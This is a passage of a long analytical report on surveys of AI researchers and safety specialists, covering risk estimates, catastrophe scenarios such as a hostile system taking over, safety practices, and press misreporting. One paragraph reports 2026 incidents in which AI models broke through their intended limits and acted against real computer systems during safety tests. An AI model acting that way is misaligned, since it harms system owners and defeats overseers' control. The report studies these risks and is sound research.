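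The statement says that the world "may need the option" to buy time and asks for tools that would make a slowdown possible, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. A researcher who would have chosen "current speed" or even "somewhat faster" in the 2023 survey could therefore sign it as a precaution. The signatories' personal comments, published with the statement, show how much they differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, and would like companies to begin designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

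The statement is better evidence than a survey for some purposes, because it shows that more than a thousand people inside these companies, including several who run them, will publicly ask for the means to slow their own work. The request came at an awkward time, because Fortune reports that the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting and selectively releasing advanced models with few clear rules. People who lacked confidence in the government's recent handling of AI could still sign if they believed an international effort would need its support.

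To find out how many of their colleagues agree, someone would have to ask a random sample of the companies' technical staff, anonymously, whether they support or reject the same request. A second question could ask whether respondents would use the tools today if they existed, and those answers could be compared with the answers of the researchers who preferred slower progress in 2023.

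## What language-processing researchers believe, and what they think their colleagues believe

John Schulman signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly to help people in AI learn that others shared his view. Researchers mostly have to guess what their colleagues think, and a survey can check those guesses. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked natural language processing (NLP) researchers whether they agreed with 32 statements about the field, and how many of their colleagues they thought would agree.

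The team ran the survey because wrong guesses about colleagues' beliefs waste effort. A young researcher may avoid a topic she considers important because she thinks reviewers won't value it. Others may argue at length for a view that nearly everyone already holds, or build an argument on a premise that half the field rejects. The team took the idea from surveys of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, who suspected that a field's received wisdom often reflects what most people in it think the majority believes.

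### Who answered

The survey ran in May and June 2022 and was open to anyone doing NLP research. The published results cover only people who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's scholarly society. Michael and colleagues counted 6,323 such people. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 said they qualified, or about 5% of the 6,323.

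This 5% is not a response rate like AI Impacts' 15%, because the team mostly advertised an open link instead of writing to a fixed list, and nobody knows how many eligible authors saw it. The team posted the link on Twitter, the ACL mailing list, Slack channels and WeChat, handed out flyers and stickers at ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin, and wrote personally to some of the field's most prolific authors. It gave $10 to charity for each respondent. More respondents came through Twitter (37%) than through any other channel, and about three quarters of all respondents used Twitter to follow the field.

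The advertisements also disclosed the subject. LINGUIST List's *Call for Participation in the NLP Community Metasurvey* told readers that the team wanted to study how the community "may mis-model itself". People with strong opinions about the field's controversies may have been more eager to respond, and some respondents may have adjusted their guesses because they expected a surprise.

Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while people in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Students were also underrepresented, at 35% of respondents and 53% of members, but the share of women was similar in both groups. The comparison is imperfect because some members had not recently published two papers. The team chose not to reweight the answers. With only about 26 respondents from Asia and the Pacific, reweighting would have magnified the views of a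 few people who may not have been typical of the region.

### Two answers to each statement

Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement. The scale had no neutral option, and the instructions asked anyone with even a slight leaning to pick a side. Those who couldn't could answer that the question was ill-posed, that they knew too little or that they preferred not to say. The percentages exclude these answers and count weak agreement as agreement.

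Respondents then guessed what share of the eligible authors who took a side would agree. They chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the team counted each guess as the midpoint of its range. In its scenario question, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts about their fellow panelists, but did not separately ask for their own views.

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Only 17% of respondents agreed that scaling up existing techniques, with resources that could exist this century, would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree. This 30-point gap is the largest in the survey.

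Counting each guess as the midpoint of its range adds some error. If every respondent had picked the correct range, the average guess would have been 10%, not 17%. But this method can shift a guess by at most ten points, so it can't account for a gap of 30 points.

### What they believed in 2022

The table shows results from the conference version of the paper (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023). The last column is the share who agreed minus the average guess.

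| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% | −30 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% | +14 |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 38% | +12 |
| Some important problems will require built-in assumptions designed by experts | 51% | 37% | +14 |
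| One of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will probably draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 42% | +19 |
| NLP should use more insights from neighboring sciences | 82% | 53% | +29 |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% | +2 |
| A model also trained on images or other data could understand language | 67% | 60% | +7 |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% | 0 |
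| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% | +2 |
| Automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% | +16 |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% | −1 |

Respondents outside the 17% may still have considered scaling useful. The statement covers every important problem in the field, so anyone who could think of one that needed a new idea had a reason to reject it. Most respondents regarded recent large models as significant steps toward AGI, but most also thought the field was putting too much effort into scale. Asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, 33% chose new ways of formulating problems and designing tasks, and 27% chose more hardware and data.

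The statements about understanding were about what some future model could do with enough data and computing power, so respondents could agree with them without believing that the models of 2022 understood anything. The team left "understand" undefined and asked respondents to use the meaning they thought the field should adopt. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans were overrepresented in the survey, and if their share of respondents had matched their share of ACL members, overall agreement would have been about 46% instead of 51%.

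The survey also left AGI undefined. Among respondents who thought AGI should be a priority, 74% saw recent progress as a step toward it, compared with 37% of those who didn't. But concern about large effects didn't depend on accepting the idea of AGI, since 23% of all respondents thought AI could plausibly transform society this century but did not consider AGI a priority.

### The statement about nuclear war

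Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed at least weakly that it is "plausible" that the decisions of AI systems could lead, within this century, to a catastrophe no less severe than an "all-out nuclear war".

Michael and colleagues point out that "plausible" can mean anything from possible to likely, so people who put the chance at 1% and at 40% could both agree with this statement. In the AI Impacts survey of the same summer, the median researcher gave extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance, and a respondent with that view could have either agreed or disagreed here.

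Agreement also doesn't imply a belief in human extinction, since many people could survive a nuclear war. Respondents could agree without expecting AGI, too. In their comments, some called the idea of an AI-caused catastrophe ridiculous because nobody would hand an AI system the "big red button". Others imagined a minor warning system making a mistake during a tense standoff between countries, which could happen with an ordinary program.

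Nearly a quarter of respondents (23%) agreed with the statement but still expected NLP research to do more good than harm. Those who expected a good overall effect were less likely to consider such a catastrophe plausible (32%) than other respondents (60%).

Some people who disagreed may still have been worried about AI. Some would have agreed if the statement had used a milder comparison than nuclear war. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people choose the training data and decide where to use the system. A respondent who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could also disagree, since the terrorists would be making the decisions. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% understates how many respondents were seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. That is probably right for negative effects in general, but the figure could just as well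 overstate concern about a catastrophe caused by AI decisions, because it includes people who meant only that they couldn't rule one out.

Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) agreed more often than other respondents. The team suggests that groups often harmed by technology may have less faith in society's ability to manage it.

### Why the guesses were wrong

People learn what their field thinks from talks, papers and social media, where some views get far more attention than others. In 2022 much of the discussion was about large models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. Researchers who doubted that scaling was enough could easily have concluded that they were in a small minority and kept quiet, which would have made other doubters feel isolated too. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it would explain why respondents guessed, on average, that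 only 53% of them wanted more work with neighboring sciences, when 82% did.

But respondents may have been unsure what their colleagues believed. If everyone had ticked the middle range, or ticked ranges at random, the average guess would have been 50% for every statement. The average guess for scaling was close to that, at 47%, so the survey's largest gap may reflect ignorance more than a mistaken belief. Michael and colleagues mention this possibility, which also weakens one of their positive findings. They take the accurate average guess about text-only models (49%, against 51% who agreed) as a sign that researchers know the issue is controversial, but random guesses would have had an equally accurate average.

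Respondents underestimated their colleagues' support for linguistics, and uncertainty can't explain the error. They were evenly split on whether explicit linguistic structure would be necessary, so uncertain people should have guessed correctly on average, but the average guess was 38%. They also underestimated agreement with the statements on built-in expert assumptions and on the influence of linguistics by 2030, and they expected hardware and data to be the most popular choice for the source of future advances. In each case, respondents overestimated how much their colleagues believed in scale.

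The guesses may also have been right about the field and the sample unrepresentative. If 47% of the field agreed about scaling, the survey would have found 17% only if people who disagreed were more than four times as likely to take it as people who agreed, which is hard to believe. For linguistic structure, a ratio of 1.6 would be enough, and a survey that spread through Twitter and the organizers' personal networks could easily have had a bias of that size. Uncertainty could therefore account for the largest gaps and a skewed sample for some of the smaller ones, although the skew would have to favor linguistics in each case.

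The team knew where respondents worked, so it could check whether the mix of academic and industry researchers skewed the results. Academics made up 73% of the sample, and 82% of them thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of respondents in industry. On average, respondents guessed that 61% would agree, so those who pictured a field with more industry researchers may have judged their colleagues' views correctly. This doesn't explain the gap on the question about neighboring sciences, where even industry respondents agreed more often (68%) than the average guess implied.

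When asked how many colleagues accept an extreme claim about scaling, respondents may also have answered an easier question, such as how many are enthusiastic about large models in general. The survey answers suggest that dividing researchers into supporters and critics of scaling is a poor guide to individual opinions. When the team looked for groups of opinions that go together, the closest match to this division accounted for only 11.7% of the variation in answers.

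More confident respondents did not guess more accurately. The 5% who were completely confident in their guesses missed by an average of 21 percentage points, slightly more than any other group. The average guess can also be accurate when individual guesses are far off. For example, 41% agreed that governments should regulate NLP systems and the average guess was 35%, but nearly a third of respondents had guessed below 20%. Organizers could separate misjudgment from uncertainty by inviting a random sample of authors, letting them enter an exact percentage and paying them for accuracy.

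### After ChatGPT

The survey closed about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the best-known large language models were GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. In the 2023 conference version, Michael and colleagues warned that views might have changed since GPT-4. They added that the newest systems relied on new training techniques as well as scale, which makes the scaling statement hard to judge in hindsight.

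The expectations about linguistics have fared worse so far. Leading systems still learn from data and do not depend on grammars or diagrams of meaning that linguists write by hand. This doesn't strictly refute the half of respondents who thought linguistic structure would be necessary, because they would be right if even one important problem couldn't be solved without it. But it does count against using "surprisingly popular" voting to interpret the survey. That method picks the answer that proves more popular than respondents predicted, and it works well for facts that only an informed minority knows. Here it would have favored linguistic structure, and Michael and colleagues sensibly decline to treat such answers as true.

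The AAAI asked a broader group of researchers about scaling for a report it published in March 2025. The panel of 24 researchers who wrote it included Stuart Russell, Oren Etzioni and Thomas Dietterich, who had disagreed publicly about earlier surveys. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people answered the accompanying survey. About two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Just over half were in North America.

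Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reports that 76% of all 475 respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, but far fewer people may have answered that question. Respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI systems with physical bodies. If a similar share chose AGI, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people, who chose the subject because it interested them.

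Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* says the question was about large language models, but the question covered all current approaches, so respondents' doubt was broader. Their doubt was still not a forecast that AGI is far away, since a researcher who thinks AGI needs one more good idea may expect someone to have it next year.

The result is similar to the 17% from 2022, but the two figures can't show a trend. The 2022 question was about solving NLP problems with existing techniques, while the 2025 question was about reaching AGI, and by then "current approaches" included methods that hardly anyone used in 2022. Both groups expect AI to need more than learning from data. AAAI also asked about symbolic methods, in which programs follow explicit rules of logic. Of those who answered, 62% thought these would have to make up at least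 half of the techniques in a system that reasons as well as people do.

Henry Kautz, a panel member, told Gizmodo that even AI researchers underestimate the best systems, and that perceptions lag behind the technology by a year or two. If he is right, people who answered AAAI's survey were partly judging the models of 2023.

AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presented a video discussion that December in which several panel members returned to AGI. The systems have changed more since then, and agents now often finish day-long software tasks. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses the panel saw in early 2025, including poor long-term planning, an inability to keep learning and no human-like memory for events. Day-long software tasks require a good deal of planning, so the objection about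 planning is now much weaker, but finishing them doesn't show that a system can keep learning after its training ends.

This progress doesn't settle whether the 76% were right. Researchers would first have to agree on what counts as AGI, and then on whether the systems that reached it were scaled-up versions of 2025 approaches or something new. The same dispute could arise in mathematics if a model learns to prove theorems by practicing against a program that checks each step. One researcher could credit scaling and another the checker, which is the kind of symbolic program that many of AAAI's respondents thought necessary.

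## What AI safety and governance specialists say

Most respondents in the surveys so far build or study AI systems, and many had hardly thought about how those systems might cause a catastrophe. AI safety researchers and AI governance specialists study this question professionally. Safety researchers look for ways to keep advanced systems under control, and governance specialists study the rules that companies and governments should follow. Organizers poll these specialists separately because they know the arguments and objections. They can also answer questions that would mean little to a typical conference author, such as which kind of failure is most likely.

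People who think the danger from AI is negligible have little reason to spend a career on it, so many specialists were probably worried before they became experts. Their concern is therefore weak evidence that studying the subject leads people to worry. Payments and vague invitations can reduce nonresponse bias, but they can't remove this selection, which happened years before the survey.

### Two surveys published in 2021

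In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. The recipients were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centers and the funder Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI.

Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett ran a longer survey in August 2020 and published it in 2021. They wrote to 135 safety and governance researchers at a wider range of organizations, and 75 replied.

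| Survey | Response rate | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger | 38% | Chance that the future is drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
| Bensinger | 38% | The same, because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett | 56% | Chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time | 10% | 23% |
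| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett | 56% | The same, within 50 years | 5% | 12% |

Carlier and his colleagues mainly wanted to know what specialists thought such a catastrophe would look like. They told respondents to assume that one had happened and asked for the probability of each of five scenarios:

- A single hostile system quickly becomes able to take over the world.
- Many systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, push humans aside.
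- Systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people gradually lose influence over the future.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans far worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Respondents disagreed strongly despite these similar medians. Although 96% of them gave at least one scenario 10% or less, every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

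A skeptic could argue that specialists who disagree about how a catastrophe would happen must believe in it for some other reason. A specialist could reply that several separate routes to disaster raise the total risk. The survey doesn't resolve this disagreement, but it shows that specialists change their minds. Since their first year in the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for the scenario with a single hostile system, the best-known argument for worrying about AI.

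*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* defined a catastrophe "due to AI" very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. In the discussion below it, a reader objected that this combines the danger of too much AI with the danger of too little. One of the organizers defended this but agreed that the instructions should have explained it. A respondent who feared a disaster that better AI could have prevented might therefore have included it in the 10%.

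### How much selection can explain

*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the survey by Carlier and his colleagues with earlier surveys of the wider field. It wrongly described the general researchers' median of 5% as a share of experts. The specialists' median of 10% is twice as high, and close to the 9% that AI Impacts found in 2023 among general researchers who had thought a lot about the subject.

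A rough calculation shows that fairly weak selection could produce the difference between the means. In 2023, general researchers gave extinction or disempowerment a mean probability of about 16%. That is the mean one would get if half of them averaged 2% and the other half 30%. Suppose people in the more worried half were three times as likely to go into safety or governance work. The specialists' mean would then be

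(2% + 3 × 30%) / 4 = 23%

This matches the survey by Carlier and his colleagues, even if nobody changed their estimate after joining the field. A threefold difference in how likely people are to choose a career is modest, though it may be large for answering an email. Selection would have to be much stronger to produce Bensinger's mean of 40%. Even if nobody from the less worried half joined, the mean would be only 30%, so the field would also have to attract the most worried members of the other half.

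The wording of the questions is another possible cause, since both surveys of specialists asked about losing most of the future's potential value, which could happen without extinction or disempowerment. Selection may also favor knowledge as well as worry, if people join the field because they have examined the arguments and found them convincing. To separate the two, survey organizers could question newcomers when they start and again several years later, including those who leave.

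The gap between the two surveys is also larger than the gap between the lower one and the surveys of general researchers. The median answer to Bensinger's second question was three times as high as the median in the survey by Carlier and his colleagues, even though Bensinger's question left out deliberate misuse and so should have drawn lower answers. MIRI staff, who gave a mean of 80%, made up five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. Without those five, his mean would still be about 35%. The answer format may also have mattered, because Bensinger let people enter any number, while Carlier and his colleagues offered a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger also thought that knowing his views might have influenced some respondents.

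### What AI companies should do

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked specialists whether companies trying to build AGI should adopt each of 50 safety and governance practices. They invited 92 people from universities, think tanks, nonprofits and the companies themselves, and 51 (55%) replied. About half of the respondents worked at the companies.

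On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each practice and fewer than 5% disagreed. The table shows mean ratings for some of them, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Practice | Mean |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before releasing a model | 1.9 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Have third parties audit models | 1.8 |
| Restrict how people can use models | 1.8 |
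| Have testers attack the model to find its flaws ("red teaming") | 1.8 |
| Pause development if dangerous capabilities appear | 1.6 |
| Register large training runs with a government body | 1.1 |
| Notify a government body before releasing a powerful model | 0.9 |
| Avoid releasing models far more capable than existing ones | 0.6 |
| Notify other AGI companies before releasing a powerful model | 0.4 |

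Only the last practice lacked majority support, with about 42% in favor. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, and they are probably right. Almost everyone would agree that a company should assess a model's risks before releasing it, but they may disagree about who should do this and what result should stop the release.

Company staff agreed more on average (1.54) than people in civil society (1.36) or academics (1.16). Schuett and colleagues call these differences highly significant, but their test evidently treated every rating as a separate observation. The test counts pairs in which one group's value is higher. With 25 company staff and 13 academics there are only 325 pairs of people, but the reported count is 325,295. One person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. Company staff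 agreed less on average than academics with notifying a government body before release (0.5 compared with 1.5), although this difference was not statistically significant.

Companies and lawmakers have since adopted several of the most popular practices, at least in part. In 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already red teaming their models and working on tests for dangerous capabilities. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025, outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research and government institutes in the United States and Britain were working on such tests too. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers releasing a new frontier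 model to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require an outside audit.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes several incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI models broke through their intended limits and acted against real computer systems. Some of these happened during AI companies' own safety tests, a practice that 98% of the 2023 respondents had endorsed. The incidents showed how much the details of such testing matter, but the survey had not asked how to carry it out safely.

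### Ranking risks and research

In later surveys, specialists chose between worthwhile options, which tells readers more than whether they think each one is a good idea. O'Brien and colleagues asked which technical research would reduce severe harm most for the money. Of the 515 researchers they invited between December 2024 and February 2025, 53 answered. Respondents rated only the research areas they knew well, from a list of 105.

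Each area received two ratings from 1 to 5, one for importance and one for tractability. An area was important if solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of harm on the scale of 100 deaths or $10 billion, and tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25.

Predicting which new abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). But the importance rating of 5.00 came from only three people. A fourth rating of 3 would have lowered the score to 19.1 and moved the area to about fifth place. The scores for two lower-ranked areas are more reliable because more people rated them. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden abilities in models (18.6), and nine rated the monitoring of AI agents (19.7).

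Selection affects this ranking too. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written leading papers in each area, so the ranking largely compares how highly different groups rate their own work. Yet some areas got low tractability ratings even from their own experts. Respondents gave access control, which limits who can reach a model and how, 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, so they evidently thought that spending $10 million on it would achieve little.

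*AI Security Priorities* (2026) used a similar method with even fewer people. Fourteen workshop participants scored ways to improve AI security, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) involved dozens of researchers but isn't a survey. Its organizers revised a draft over several rounds until it expressed points of broad agreement, so it can't show how many participants would have ranked the priorities differently.

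The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* compared risks instead of research. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures. With practical precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%. If the catastrophes would all come together or not at all, the chance of at least one is no higher than the largest single estimate, 21.5%. If they are independent, 18 risks of 10% each give

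1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

The panel's answers are compatible with anything in this range.

### Interviews about automated AI research

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers, most of whom were not safety specialists, about AI systems that do AI research. They had invited 182 people. Of the 25 who agreed, seven had written relevant papers, eight came from related conference workshops, and ten came through recommendations and contacts from a safety training program. Interest in the subject therefore shaped the sample, which weakens the finding that most interviewees considered automating AI research a severe and urgent risk.

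The interviews are more useful for explaining why researchers disagree. Staff of leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Company researchers said they had seen one objection after another proved wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some interviewees pointed out that firm believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and others noted that companies have a reason to impress investors.

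Field and colleagues also asked about "red lines", limits that, if crossed, should trigger a major response from companies or governments. Opinions were split. One interviewee argued that defining such a limit more precisely makes it less relevant to the danger it is meant to prevent. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep the models internal and four expected a public release. If the ten are right, outsiders would need such reports to know that a company had crossed a red line.

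### Foreign policy and national security experts

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed people who mostly know more about governments than about AI. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses from April to June 2026, 237 of them complete. CFR recruited respondents from its members and a network of foreign policy institutes. Among those who described themselves, 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science, 84% lived in North America and 41% were 65 or older.

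More than 80% of respondents expected international AI governance in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than to coherent, and only 5% thought that domestic institutions such as courts and regulators would keep pace with AI. This is compatible with the specialists' near-unanimity in 2023 about what companies should do, because people can agree on that and still doubt that governments will make companies do it.

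Among CFR's respondents, 54% expected the ability to build the most advanced systems to spread to dozens of countries and other groups, while 46% expected a few to keep it. Answers varied widely by age, with 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration but only 32% of those 65 and older. A younger sample could have had a majority expecting concentration.

In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal overstate one result when they write that more than 70% consider a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. In CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents said how much each of seven events would shift their forecasts if it happened. More than 70% thought an accident would make governance more coherent, but respondents did not have to say which trigger was most likely.

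Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. They sent 350 invitations through professional networks and received 111 completed surveys between April and July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the U.S. government and 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, so the sample may overrepresent officials who already considered AI important.

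The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a web summary, wrongly reports that 33% of respondents expected this to happen. Most respondents put the chance of extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%. A respondent who gave 33% for loss of control and 1% for extinction must think that at most about 3% of the futures in which AI escapes control would lead to extinction within 50 years. Many safety researchers would find that very optimistic. The practitioners surveyed may have had smaller and more local failures in mind, and the answer ranges offered for extinction may also have encouraged low estimates.

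The AI safety and governance specialists surveyed were much more enthusiastic about red lines than the AI researchers Field interviewed. Almost all (96%) said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 70% opposed letting AI start military actions that could escalate a conflict between countries. Both limits restrict what people let AI do, which is easier to define than a level of ability AI must not reach.

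The report's foreword states that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. This is true of 61% of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, but those people, about 34 in all, make up 31% of the full sample. Many of the others declined to name an acceptable level of risk.

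## How the press has reported the results

The web summary of the Institute for Security and Technology's survey misreported one of the survey's own findings, and journalists working quickly from an abstract have made similar mistakes. Some of these errors exaggerated researchers' concern about AI, and others understated it.

### "Half of AI researchers"

The best-known claim appeared in the *New York Times* in March 2023. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) wrote that a 2022 survey had questioned over 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", and that half of them saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment. They compared this to boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had warned of a 10% chance of a fatal crash. A month later, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking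 That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) used an asteroid as his analogy and wrote that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction.

Both essays relied on the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which received 738 responses. Only 149 people answered the general version of the extinction question (median 5%), and 162 answered the version about loss of control (median 10%). So half of the people asked about loss of control gave at least 10%, but fewer than half did on the general version, which is closer to the *Times* essay's wording.

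The *Times* essay correctly included disempowerment, which Tegmark left out. But it misdescribed the respondents. AI Impacts had contacted researchers who published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, regardless of where they worked. The comparison with a plane is also misleading. A flight is over in hours, whereas neither question in the 2022 survey had a time limit. Engineers can also estimate the risk of a crash from tests and accident records, which don't exist for advanced AI.

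The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the claim false in a Techdirt article, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, and asked both publications for corrections. She cited a count by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who found that only 81 people had given a probability of 10% or more. That is half of the 162 people who answered the question about control. Weiss-Blatt was right that 81 people, some of them students, are not half of all AI researchers.

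However, the small number matters less than she suggests. The survey software chose these 162 people at random, so the share of them giving at least 10% should be within about eight percentage points of the share among all respondents. In 2023, when 661 people answered the same version, 51% gave at least 10%. Generalizing from the respondents to the whole field is much harder, because 83% of the people contacted in 2022 did not reply.

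The count of 81 also excludes answers to the question about the long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2022, 48% of the 559 people who answered that question, or about 268, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for the book Nate Soares co-wrote, cites this result and keeps the phrase "extremely bad", which makes it more careful than the 2023 essays. However, it gives the number of respondents as 738 and doesn't mention that the question assumed HLMI would exist.

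Techdirt also treated the lack of a peer-reviewed publication as a sign of poor quality. Grace points out that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* had already published the nearly identical 2016 survey. The journal published the 2022 and 2023 results in October 2025.

### The questions that respondents seemed to skip

Techdirt presented the 149 and 162 answers as 20% and 22% of all respondents. It mentioned that AI Impacts had asked only some people, but a reader who sees such low percentages can easily assume that everyone else refused to answer. Grace has also had to correct this misunderstanding about the 2023 survey, in which each respondent was meant to get one of three versions of the extinction question.

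| Version, 2023 | Answers | Share of all 2,778 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 48% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 24% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 24% |
| Any of the three | 2,637 | 95% |

The third row covers only about a quarter of the respondents because the survey software decided who saw which version of the question, without regard to their opinions. If the rest had chosen to skip the question, the result would be worth little, because those who answered might be the most worried. Only 141 people answered none of the three versions, and 128 of them had quit before the end of the survey. Nearly all respondents (97%) answered the question about the long-run outcome.

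Splitting the sample made the results less precise, but it let AI Impacts learn how much the wording mattered. With 655 answers, the margin of error is about four percentage points, compared with about two if all 2,778 people had answered.

The 2022 figures need more caution because the two extinction questions got 311 answers in total, from 42% of the respondents. AI Impacts gave the questions only to a subset, and more than a quarter of the respondents did not finish the survey.

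### The 5% median in the headlines

AI Impacts released its 2023 results as a preprint, and in early January 2024 many headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The 5% is the median answer, which several outlets misread.

The technology news site Decrypt reported that only around 5% of respondents saw a high chance of extinction, but it had mistaken a probability from the survey for a share of respondents. If a "high" chance means at least 10%, the true share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question. The Forecasting Research Institute made the opposite mistake in the first version of its paper on three scenarios by presenting an expected share of panelists as a probability.

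Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* states that a majority thought there was a 5% chance of an existential threat, but it should have said "at least 5%". Grace and colleagues found that 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. About 20% therefore gave an answer of at least 5% but below 10%, so a majority cannot have answered 5%.

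Semafor also wrote that nearly 58% agreed AI "could trigger catastrophic consequences". AI Impacts had not asked respondents whether they agreed with such a statement. It asked for probabilities, and even someone who answers 1% thinks a catastrophe could happen. At least 64% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above zero, so by that standard Semafor's figure is too low. Semafor correctly reported that respondents disagreed widely and expected many milestones sooner than before.

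Other outlets attached the correct numbers to the wrong group or the wrong statistic:

- The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* reported that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or another extremely bad outcome. The 48% applies only to the optimists, meaning respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and it is the share who gave at least 5%. Among all respondents the share was 58%.
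- Gizmodo correctly applied this result to the optimists, but reported that about half of them gave a "non-zero" probability. The true share giving more than zero must be at least as high as the share giving 5% or more, and is probably much higher.
- BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* attributed a 5% chance of extinction to "over 1,500" researchers. This is probably the 58%, which comes to almost 1,600 people, again without the words "at least".
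- IFLScience called the 5% a mean, although the mean answer to the general version was 16.2%.

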